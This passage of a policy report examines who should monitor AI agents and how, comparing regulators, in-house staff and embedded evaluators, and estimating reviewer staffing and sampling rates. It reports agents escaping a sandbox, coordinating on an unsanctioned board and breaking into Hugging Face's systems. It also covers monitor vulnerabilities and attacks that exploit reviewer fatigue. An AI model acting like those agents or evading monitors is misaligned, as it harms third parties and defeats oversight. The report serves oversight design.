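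A live feed would have shown the withdrawals sooner, but by then there was little time left to save the bank. Supervisors needed a rule for the slower stage before the withdrawals, such as an automatic limit on growth if a serious weakness was still unresolved after six months. The bank would then have to persuade supervisors to lift the limit, and they would not have to build a case for imposing it.

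### Boeing: approval by the company's own employees

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of some manufacturers approve parts of an aircraft's design on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft well and can inspect work every day, but the manufacturer pays them and decides their promotions.

The Federal Aviation Administration authorised some Boeing employees to represent it in certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. The final report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds.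 The committee found that some of the employees authorised to represent the agency knew about the test and did not tell it.

The same report cites a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees, who acted for the regulator. Of those who replied, 39% perceived undue pressure from their employer, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey didn't measure how many approvals were wrong.

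The committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled the agency's own engineers at Boeing's urging, so moving the work back to the FAA would not have solved the whole problem. In 2020 Congress strengthened the FAA's control over who may act on its behalf and prohibited interference with their work. A financial regulator that let a bank's employees monitor the bank's AI agents would need similar protections. It should appoint those employees itself and receive their alarms directly, and the bank should need its approval to dismiss them. Even then, the employees might hesitate to cause trouble for colleagues they will work with for years.

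### Independence from industry and from politicians

Fees can make a regulator dependent on the firms it supervises. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw US savings banks, received 12% to 15% of its revenue from Washington Mutual, which failed in 2008. A Senate subcommittee reported in 2011 that examiners had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank over five years, but the agency was slow to force changes. The bank could have switched regulators and taken its fees with it.

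With AI developers, the dependence could be greater. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier US companies at roughly five. If five companies paid equal fees, each would provide 20% of the regulator's income. A fixed levy set by law, which no company could avoid by changing regulators, would reduce the companies' influence. Funding the regulator from general taxation would remove that influence, but would let legislators cut the budget after an unpopular decision.

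A regulator that is close to local businesses may also be more lenient. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Sumit Agarwal and colleagues studied US banks that state and federal supervisors took turns examining on a fixed schedule. Federal supervisors lowered the banks' ratings about twice as often as state supervisors did. The study linked the difference to state supervisors' concern for the local economy and, to some extent, their resources.

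Another common worry is that staff move between regulators and industry, so examiners may go easy on a future employer. Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the idea that this explained the states' leniency. It could still happen in AI, where companies can pay far more than governments. But a complete ban on hiring from industry would leave a regulator without people who understand the models. The regulator would lose less expertise if it made staff wait before joining a company they had supervised and banned them from owning its shares.

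A regulator's protection from politicians depends largely on how its leaders are appointed and removed. Fixed terms help only if leaders cannot easily be removed early. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, about four years before Hanson's term was due to end. The remaining commissioners may take his dismissal into account when they next consider closing a plant.

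Political direction can also make regulation stricter. The advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of advanced models under criteria it had not specified. LawAI, a legal research organisation, said the decision to impose export controls on the Fable model might have been wise, but criticised the Commerce Department for using improvised and possibly questionable legal authority and giving the company no due process. Companies cannot prepare for unpublished criteria, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials apply them equally to political allies. Published criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal would help with both problems, and an emergency order could stay in force during the appeal.

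### What European authorities can order

The AI Act divides enforcement between the European Commission, which acts through its AI Office, and national authorities. The Commission supervises general-purpose models, the kind most agents run on. It can demand documents, test a model, and obtain access to its programming interface or source code. It can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since August 2026 it has been able to impose fines, with the same maximum as for breaches of the high-risk duties.

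The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that the Commission interprets this to include serious cybersecurity breaches, although its guidelines are not binding. The guidelines matter because only the Commission enforces these rules. The AI Office is part of the Commission, which is a political institution, so it has less formal independence than a separate agency would.

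National authorities supervise most high-risk systems. The Act requires these authorities to act independently and have adequate resources. Reed and colleagues explain that the existing financial regulator is the authority for many systems used by banks. An authority can inspect a system's documentation and data, and in some circumstances its source code. If the system breaks the rules, the authority can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it, generally within 15 working days at most.

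These powers are strong but slow. A company usually has 15 days to report a serious incident involving a high-risk system after becoming aware of it, or two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. The Act does not give authorities a live feed. An authority could remove a faulty system from the market, but it would probably learn of the fault long after the imaginary bank's 20-minute time budget had passed.

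### Three proposals in the US Congress

As of 4 December 2026, members of Congress had made three substantial proposals for regulating advanced AI, and none was law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each proposal would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

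| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Senator Schiff | Representative Trahan |
| Stage | Discussion draft | Announced on 3 December | Revision of a July bill |
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Main control | Binding safety standards; power to block release | Government approval before release | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |

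The SAFE AI Act comes closest to placing a monitor with a regulator. Its evaluators would test models both before companies used them internally and before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, could require developers to limit how fast capabilities grow and to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors also promise civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. That authority would begin almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months.

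Schiff's proposal leaves the testing to outside organisations. In September, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) had supported a legal requirement for independent monitors inside AI companies. The MONITOR Act would add a licensing system, which Hashim and colleagues say would formalise the administration's current practice of approving releases.

The FRONTIER Act has changed since Representative Obernolte introduced it on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), so the details here, which describe the July version, should be checked against the revised text. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a bank that only used such a model would not count as a frontier developer. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supported the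 July bill, explained that the Commerce Department would license private verifiers and intervene only when a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers would have had 72 hours to report incidents, according to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*, and the GAO would have reported each year on whether auditors remained independent of the industry.

A regulator's power to test or block models is useful only if it has enough staff to use it. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposed framework in which CAISI would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block it. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Models could therefore be released before an understaffed regulator had finished evaluating them. Making developers wait for the evaluation would protect the public better, but an understaffed agency could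 then delay a safe model for months.

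## Giving the monitoring to an independent body

An independent body could supply the experts that a regulator cannot hire. Like a regulator, it would lose no sales by holding a payment, and politicians would find it harder to direct than a regulator. In AI, however, the company being monitored usually chooses the body, pays it and decides what access it gets.

The independent bodies now working inside AI companies mostly check monitors or test models. They do not run the monitors, so if an agent at one of these companies did something harmful, the company's own software and staff would have to catch it.

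### What AI evaluators do today

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, carried out the first embedded assessment of a developer's internal systems in March 2026. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR called one of them "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. This is a good argument for giving evaluators access to developers' internal systems.

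The next assessment followed an incident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their sandbox and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents coordinated the hack over several days on a shared message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days to find out how the agents had behaved and reasoned.

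The investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at data from the infrastructure. They had far too much material for three people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Their work could explain part of the incident but could not protect anyone from future ones. In October, METR's *Updates* announced another exercise, in which one employee from each organisation spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's internal monitoring.

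Charnock and colleagues, several of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, divide the design of such assessments into seven questions.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; the agents' permissions and security controls; whether models behave as intended | All three, as a minimum |
| How do they gather information? | From infrastructure, staff and documents | All three, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
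| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible one or continuously | Continuously |
| When do they assess? | When the developer chooses, periodically, after certain events or unannounced | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree all of them beforehand |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
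| Whom do they alert? | Nobody formally, a senior employee, an oversight body such as the board, or the government | A senior employee, then the board; eventually the government, if the others fail to act |

None of these options lets the evaluators stop an agent themselves.

### What running the monitor would add

If the imaginary bank hired an independent body to run the monitor on its payment agent, the body would need to receive every proposed payment before it left, along with the supplier records to compare it with. It would also need to control the gateway, or at least be able to order it to hold a payment. Anyone who broke into the body's computers could then freeze the bank's payments. Attackers already target evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no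 sensitive information.

Monitoring requires someone on duty at all hours, whereas checking can be done on weekdays. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one post takes more than four full-time employees, even before allowing for illness and holidays. METR now has six people at Anthropic, who could just about staff one post around the clock but would have little time left to assess anything.

Monitoring also exposes an independent body to more liability than evaluation does. An evaluator that misses a flaw can usually point to the limits stated in its report. A monitor that holds a genuine payment may leave a supplier unable to pay its staff, and one that releases a forged payment may cost the bank the money. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which is a lot for a nonprofit, but Knight Capital lost more than six times as much in 45 minutes. Few independent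 bodies could accept that risk without insurance or a cap on what they owe, though a very low cap would weaken their reason to be careful. A workable arrangement would have the bank cover losses from holds made in good faith and the body cover losses caused by ignoring the agreed procedure.

### Who selects the body

A company that chooses its own evaluator can choose a lenient one. Anthropic itself applies the criteria for evaluators listed in its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The criteria are sensible and include expertise in testing advanced models and independence, which excludes evaluators who own shares in the company they evaluate.

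Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will embed a team at OpenAI for six weeks from early December. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must also approve each member of the team, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A developer has to keep out people who might leak its secrets, but it could use the same power to exclude someone known for harsh findings. It should therefore have to give its reasons for rejecting anyone in writing, and an outsider should settle disputes.

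Another protection is to have more than one body. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks developers to embed several organisations and encourage them to disclose where their conclusions differ. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each covers a different subject, though, so they will not often be able to contradict one another.

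Governments have so far left the choice to the companies. Anthropic says the signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Its summary mentions no deadline, though the Accord itself may set one. Two of the proposals before Congress would use independent verification organisations, and government licensing could at least exclude the least competent of them.

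### Who pays

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, although Anthropic itself says that pooled or government funding would be better. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

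In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks that embedded evaluators have no other significant business with the developer and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture appears to fall short of the first condition, because in December 2025 it and Anthropic announced a joint business group to help Accenture's clients adopt Anthropic's models. An unfavourable report on Anthropic could damage that partnership, from which Accenture earns money.

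*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that METR says it takes no funding from the leading developers. METR acknowledges on its website, however, that developers have given it access and tokens, which are credits for using their models. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, but OpenAI will cover the cost of computing. These contributions are less worrying than a fee, though they still matter to an evaluator that could not afford to do the same research without them.

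### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on selecting and paying monitors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to change these arrangements, and described the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

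The researchers took 473 plants and randomly placed 233 of them in a new system for two years. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, so a plant could not reward or punish them. Staff from engineering colleges visited some of the plants soon after the auditor and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings had been accurate. The other 240 plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

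The old system was largely corrupt. Its auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. Many of the readings they reported were just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading complied. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reductions came from the plants that polluted most.

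Nobody can tell how much of this came from payment, because every plant in the new system got random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, and all its auditors became eligible for the accuracy bonus at the same time. Central payment might have achieved little without the repeat measurements, since auditors who don't depend on the plant for pay can still save money by inventing numbers if nobody checks them. The experiment suggests that the auditors' circumstances mattered more than their characters, because audit firms that worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one.

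An AI developer that only paid its evaluator through an industry fund would be adopting just one part of the Gujarat reform. The fund should also choose the evaluator, and a second team should repeat a sample of the tests. This is harder in AI than in Gujarat, where the researchers had plenty of auditors to assign and a second team could measure the same chimney again. A developer may have replaced its model by the time the second team arrives, so it would need to keep a copy of the version that was tested.

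### What the body can see

Evaluators used to test mainly the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. After Anthropic promised outsiders access like its employees have, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the resulting pilot as much more restrictive than promised, and Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

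The table compares the main assessments. The details of OpenAI's agreements with Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire come from *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which quotes them at length.

| Assessment | Staff and time | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | One person, three weeks | Part of the monitoring and security systems for internal agents | Public report, with redactions |
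| METR at OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident | Three people, six days in total | Records of the agents' behaviour, but no use of the model involved | Public report; no important redactions except where noted |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Six people, continuing | Similar to an employee's | No veto for Anthropic, which can require redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Two reports; limits on using conversations with staff |
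| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models and selected internal tests | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| METR at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Two planned assessments | Records and versions of the model from OpenAI's largest training run of its kind; later, a monitor | Independent, subject to OpenAI's redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Researchers embedded with OpenAI's | The internal workings of models | Some findings; the main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

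Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. That may well be useful to OpenAI, but a board should not count it as independent oversight.

It also matters who decides whether an evaluator gets more access. Transluce can request further access during its pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Charnock and colleagues would make access the default, so that a developer must give the evaluator a specific reason for each refusal. This seems better, because an evaluator who has to justify every request will ask mostly about problems it already suspects.

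Auditors mainly need people who can explain what they are looking at. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that a million documents can be as useless to an auditor as none. Under OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule prevents a junior employee's mistaken remark from being published as fact, but it also lets OpenAI withhold confirmation of embarrassing information. Apollo may still report that OpenAI declined to confirm it.

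Developers have good reason to worry about access on this scale, since evaluators may learn trade secrets and later join a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-owned computers, logs of what evaluators open, and a waiting period before they can work for a rival. Some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the METR team at Anthropic works on site with equipment the company supplies.

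### What the body can publish

Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can remove confidential information from them. The first large report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), set out to measure how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could help other developers move faster.

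METR was free to publish its main conclusions. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, summarised them in a letter to a House of Commons committee on 4 December. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for most of the acceleration. The committee had asked about the redactions, but White refused to supply the full report or the missing information, and accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

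A member of parliament therefore has METR's conclusion and a description of some of the missing evidence, but cannot tell whether METR interpreted that evidence well. METR said that much of the evidence was open to more than one interpretation. Readers have to trust METR's judgment, even though the purpose of using an outside body was to reduce the need for such trust.

There are signs that the trust is reasonable. On 5 November, the day it released this assessment, METR also published a disagreement with Anthropic in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold. By publicly disagreeing with the company that gives it access, METR showed some independence in practice, whatever its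 contract allows.

A more serious gap in OpenAI's terms is that Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will see at least one. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on internal models, so the public could miss the most important findings. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It would be safer for Transluce to also send them in confidence to a government body, so that at least one recipient had no stake in the company.

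Charnock and colleagues want developers to have only a narrow right to redact, and want the evaluator to state whether any redaction affects its conclusions. They also mention exit clauses that could let a developer withdraw before publication. Such a clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would let the company allow publication of only the favorable reports. If the agreement has one, the evaluator should be free to announce that the company used it.

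### Whom the body alerts

A quarterly report is too slow for a fault that is already doing damage, so the evaluator needs someone to contact immediately. Transluce takes disagreements about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, though it can also go directly to the committee. These steps are for disputes about the assessment. An alarm about a live agent should go first to whoever on duty can shut the agent down, and later to the board.

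Charnock and colleagues recommend making one senior employee formally responsible for responding to findings, and sending serious or unresolved concerns to the board. They would involve the government only once other channels had failed. That is sensible for most problems, since a developer will speak more openly to an evaluator that doesn't report every fault to the authorities. But the evaluator should know beforehand which events it will immediately report outside the company. An obvious example would be an agent breaking into another company's computers, because the victim needs to know.

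Evaluators also receive warnings, mainly from the developer's own staff, and a dispute at OpenAI shows how delicate this is. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

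The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

An outsider cannot tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers sent and what the policies allowed. Either way, employees who have seen three colleagues lose their jobs may hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions. A developer could reassure them by publishing a rule on what staff may tell evaluators and promising not to discipline anyone who follows it. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks for candid one-to-one conversations between evaluators and staff, but the letter's protection against retaliation covers only the evaluators.

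### Whether it can stop anything

None of the agreements at Anthropic or OpenAI described above gives evaluators the power to stop a system. Data monitoring committees in medicine come much closer to having that power, and they offer a model for AI oversight. In a large drug trial, patients and their doctors usually do not know who is taking the drug and who is taking a placebo, so they may not notice that the drug is doing harm. The committee, a small group of doctors and statisticians from outside the trial, can detect harm by comparing the two sets of patients every few months. The company or agency running the trial normally does not see the comparison.

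The company or agency usually appoints the committee and pays its members. This creates a conflict of interest, so 2006 guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration advised against members with a serious financial or professional interest in the result. Before anyone sees the results, the trial's organisers and the committee also agree on the rules for stopping the trial, which leaves less room for pressure later.

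The rules solve a statistical problem too. A standard test has a 5% chance of finding a difference where there is none. If the committee looked at the data five times and applied that test at each look, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 14%. A common solution, the O'Brien–Fleming rule, keeps the total at 5% by requiring much stronger evidence at the start. At look k out of K, the committee considers stopping if:

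**|z| ≥ c√(K ÷ k)**

Here z is the difference between the groups divided by its standard error, and c is a constant that depends on the number of looks. For five looks, c is 2.04.

| Look | z needed to stop | Chance of a difference this large if the drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.56 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 3.23 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 2.63 | 0.0084 |
| 4 | 2.28 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 2.04 | 0.041 |

A US trial of hormone treatment, part of the Women's Health Initiative, used such rules. It enrolled 16,608 postmenopausal women and was due to last about eight and a half years. The organisers required less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit. On 31 May 2002, after an average of 5.2 years, the committee recommended stopping because the number of breast cancer cases had crossed the limit and the overall risks exceeded the benefits. The treatment had led to about eight extra cases of invasive breast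 cancer a year for every 10,000 women. The participants learned in early July that they should stop taking the pills.

The committee made the recommendation and the trial's government funder made the decision, as is normal. More than five weeks passed between the recommendation and the instruction to the women. That delay was tolerable for a harm that builds up over years, but a faulty payment agent could have emptied the bank's accounts in that time.

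A committee of this kind would suit the slower harms that AI agents cause. A bank and an independent body might agree to examine a random sample of the clients the bank's agent refuses each month. If the error rate crossed the limit they had set in advance for that month, the agent would stop refusing clients and staff would take over, without any argument about whether the errors were serious enough. The contract should make the stop binding, or at least oblige the bank to publish its reasons for overruling the body. For fast harms, the body could approve the limits in the gateway and let software stop the agent.

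### Objections to today's evaluators

One objection is that too few people are qualified. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, since nobody can audit a job they do not understand. Charnock and colleagues accept that few organisations can do this work and that embedded assessments may take staff away from other research. They expect demand to increase the supply. It probably will, given that Anthropic and Accenture alone have promised $2 billion, but training people takes time and regulators will be competing to hire the same people.

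A more basic weakness is that an independent body depends on the developer for access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers no, partly because METR has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. But a developer that expelled its evaluators after promising to admit them would embarrass itself badly, which is a real deterrent while customers and politicians are paying attention. The deterrent would be weakest when the developer had most to hide, since a damaging report could then hurt it more than the embarrassment. Only a law, or a contract that the developer cannot end early, would secure the evaluators' access.

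These bodies also lack a public mandate. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. Its work has grown considerably since, but its authority still rests on agreements with companies. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI told Curi that goodwill is not enough. A private body can gain a mandate without becoming a government agency, as PJM's market monitor did when a federal regulator upheld its right to file complaints.

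The objection about personal ties is the hardest to assess. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Curi reports that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. Some critics also object to evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has long been concerned about catastrophic risks from AI.

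Friendship with a developer's staff might make an evaluator's reports too gentle, while membership of a movement that fears AI might make them too alarming. Researchers answer that their field has always been small and that people from leading laboratories are well placed to judge models. This explains the ties but does not make them harmless. Financial auditors face similar problems and have to withdraw from some cases. AI evaluators could do the same, and the whole field would not have to be excluded.

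Evaluators who work inside the company form new ties with its staff, and may find it harder to criticise people they work and socialise with. Lilian Edwards, a professor emerita of law at Newcastle University, described the arrangement to Krywko as "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". US nuclear inspectors may spend up to seven years at one plant. AI evaluators should probably move on much sooner, because a team can make friends in a few months, though each newcomer will need time to learn the systems.

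## Calculating the staff and computing power required

A bank, a regulator and a nonprofit running the same monitor would receive the same alarms, and each would need people to examine them. The number of people needed depends mainly on how often the monitor flags harmless actions. An operator can estimate this before deciding who should do the work.

### From alarms to reviewers

The time that reviewers need each day is:

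**reviewer hours = alarms × minutes per alarm ÷ 60**

The imaginary bank's agents perform 1,000,000 actions a day. Suppose 10 of these are harmful and the monitor catches 90% of them, which gives nine true detections. Suppose also that its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless actions it flags, is 0.1%. That adds about 1,000 false alarms, for a total of about 1,009 alarms. Reviewing them at five minutes each takes 84 hours a day, which requires 14 reviewers who each manage six productive hours.

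| False-alarm rate | Alarms a day | Real ones | Hours a day | Reviewers on duty | Reviewers for 100 such banks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,009 | 9 | 834 | 139 | 13,900 |
| 0.1% | 1,009 | 9 | 84 | 14 | 1,400 |
| 0.01% | 109 | 9 | 9 | 2 | 150 |

The last column gives the staff a regulator would need if it reviewed every alarm from 100 banks. The catch rate hardly affects these figures, since a monitor that caught all ten harmful actions would raise just one more alarm a day. But if the bank reduced false alarms by making the monitor less sensitive, it would have to check how many more harmful actions the monitor missed.

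Agents work every day of the year, so the bank needs 14 reviewers on duty every day. If each reviewer works 220 days a year, the bank has to employ about 23. At an assumed £60,000 each, they would cost £1.4 million a year. Alarms also come in bursts. If half of them arrived in the two hours before a payment deadline, the bank would need 21 reviewers at once to keep up.

The five minutes per alarm is also an assumption. Comparing two account numbers takes less time, but deciding whether an agent turned away a client unfairly could take an hour. If one alarm in ten took that long, the bank would need 29 reviewers instead of 14. It should therefore time its own staff on real cases before it hires anyone.

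A small staff shortage has large effects because unread alarms accumulate. Twelve reviewers can handle 864 alarms a day, which leaves 145 unread. After 30 days the backlog is 4,350 alarms, and a new one waits five days for attention. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that when the volume of material persistently exceeds capacity, people keep approving it but no longer examine it.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When alarms exceed it, the operator must slow the agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. The bank can use the formula in reverse to calculate how many actions its agents can perform without exceeding that load. With seven reviewers and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the limit is about 500,000 actions a day.

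### Alarm fatigue

Computer security teams have had too many alerts for years. A typical company's team may receive more than 17,000 a week, over 51% of them false, according to *Cutting the Fuse* (2025). Spending five minutes on each would occupy 47 analysts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts involved true attacks. The two percentages probably measure different things, since an alert can correctly report odd behaviour that turns out to be innocent.

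Because attacks are rare, even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms. At the bank, fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.0009%.

Ndichu and colleagues report that analysts cope by suppressing whole categories of alert, skimming for those marked severe and relying too much on the severity scores their tools assign. An attacker who learns these habits can hide among the alerts that analysts skip. Srikumar and Nguyen report that 71% of people working in security operations centres experience burnout, so an operator should also expect to replace reviewers often.

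Giving a tired reviewer more actions to check may make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who makes no mistakes up to a fixed number of reviews. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. With the limit at 50 reviews, 39% of dangerous actions got through when the system sent every action to the reviewer, compared with 22% when it sent 72% of actions and allowed the rest automatically.

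This result depends on the assumption that reviewers tire, and the simulation does not measure how quickly real people do. It also used only 125 actions, many of them chosen to be difficult. Still, the bank's plan has each reviewer examining 72 alarms a day, and on Turan's assumptions a reviewer would be catching only 56% of dangerous actions by the last alarm. If the bank found that its own staff had a similar limit of 50 alarms a day, it would need 20 reviewers on duty instead of 14.

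Attackers can also exploit fatigue. Turan simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among routine ones, with a reviewer whose limit was 25. When the system escalated 88% of routine actions, 50 routine actions got the malicious one approved 40% of the time. When it escalated 26%, the attack failed until the attacker sent about 100. A thief could try this on the bank by sending it many unusual but genuine invoices in one morning.

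### What a random sample can find

Inspecting actions at random doesn't depend on the monitor raising an alarm. The chance that a sample includes at least one harmful action is:

**1 − (1 − s)ʰ**

Here s is the share of actions inspected and h is the number of harmful ones. If ten of a day's actions are harmful and the bank inspects 1% of all actions, the chance of finding at least one harmful action is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. Inspecting that sample of 10,000 actions would occupy 139 reviewers, ten times as many as the bank needs for the alarms, and on nine days out of ten they would find nothing. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, they would have to inspect 26% of all actions.

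Random samples are much better at finding common faults than rare ones. If 1% of the bank's actions were wrong, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one, and four reviewers could examine it in a day. A rare fault also turns up eventually if it continues. With ten harmful actions a day and a 1% sample, the chance of having sampled at least one reaches 95% after 30 days. That may be soon enough for a slow harm such as unfair refusals, but not for payments to a thief.

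Srikumar and Nguyen point out that network engineers record as few as one in 1,000 packets, the small units in which data travels. That is enough to detect problems that involve huge numbers of packets. At the bank, a sample of one action in 1,000 would have a 1% chance of including any of the ten harmful ones.

Two experts whom Krywko interviewed disagree about sampling AI models' work. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, thinks test environments alone cannot be trusted and wants samples taken when a model does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples don't let people anticipate new problems. Both points are sound, because a sample of ordinary work is harder for a model to recognise as a test but can only contain faults that have already occurred.

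### Choosing what to review by risk

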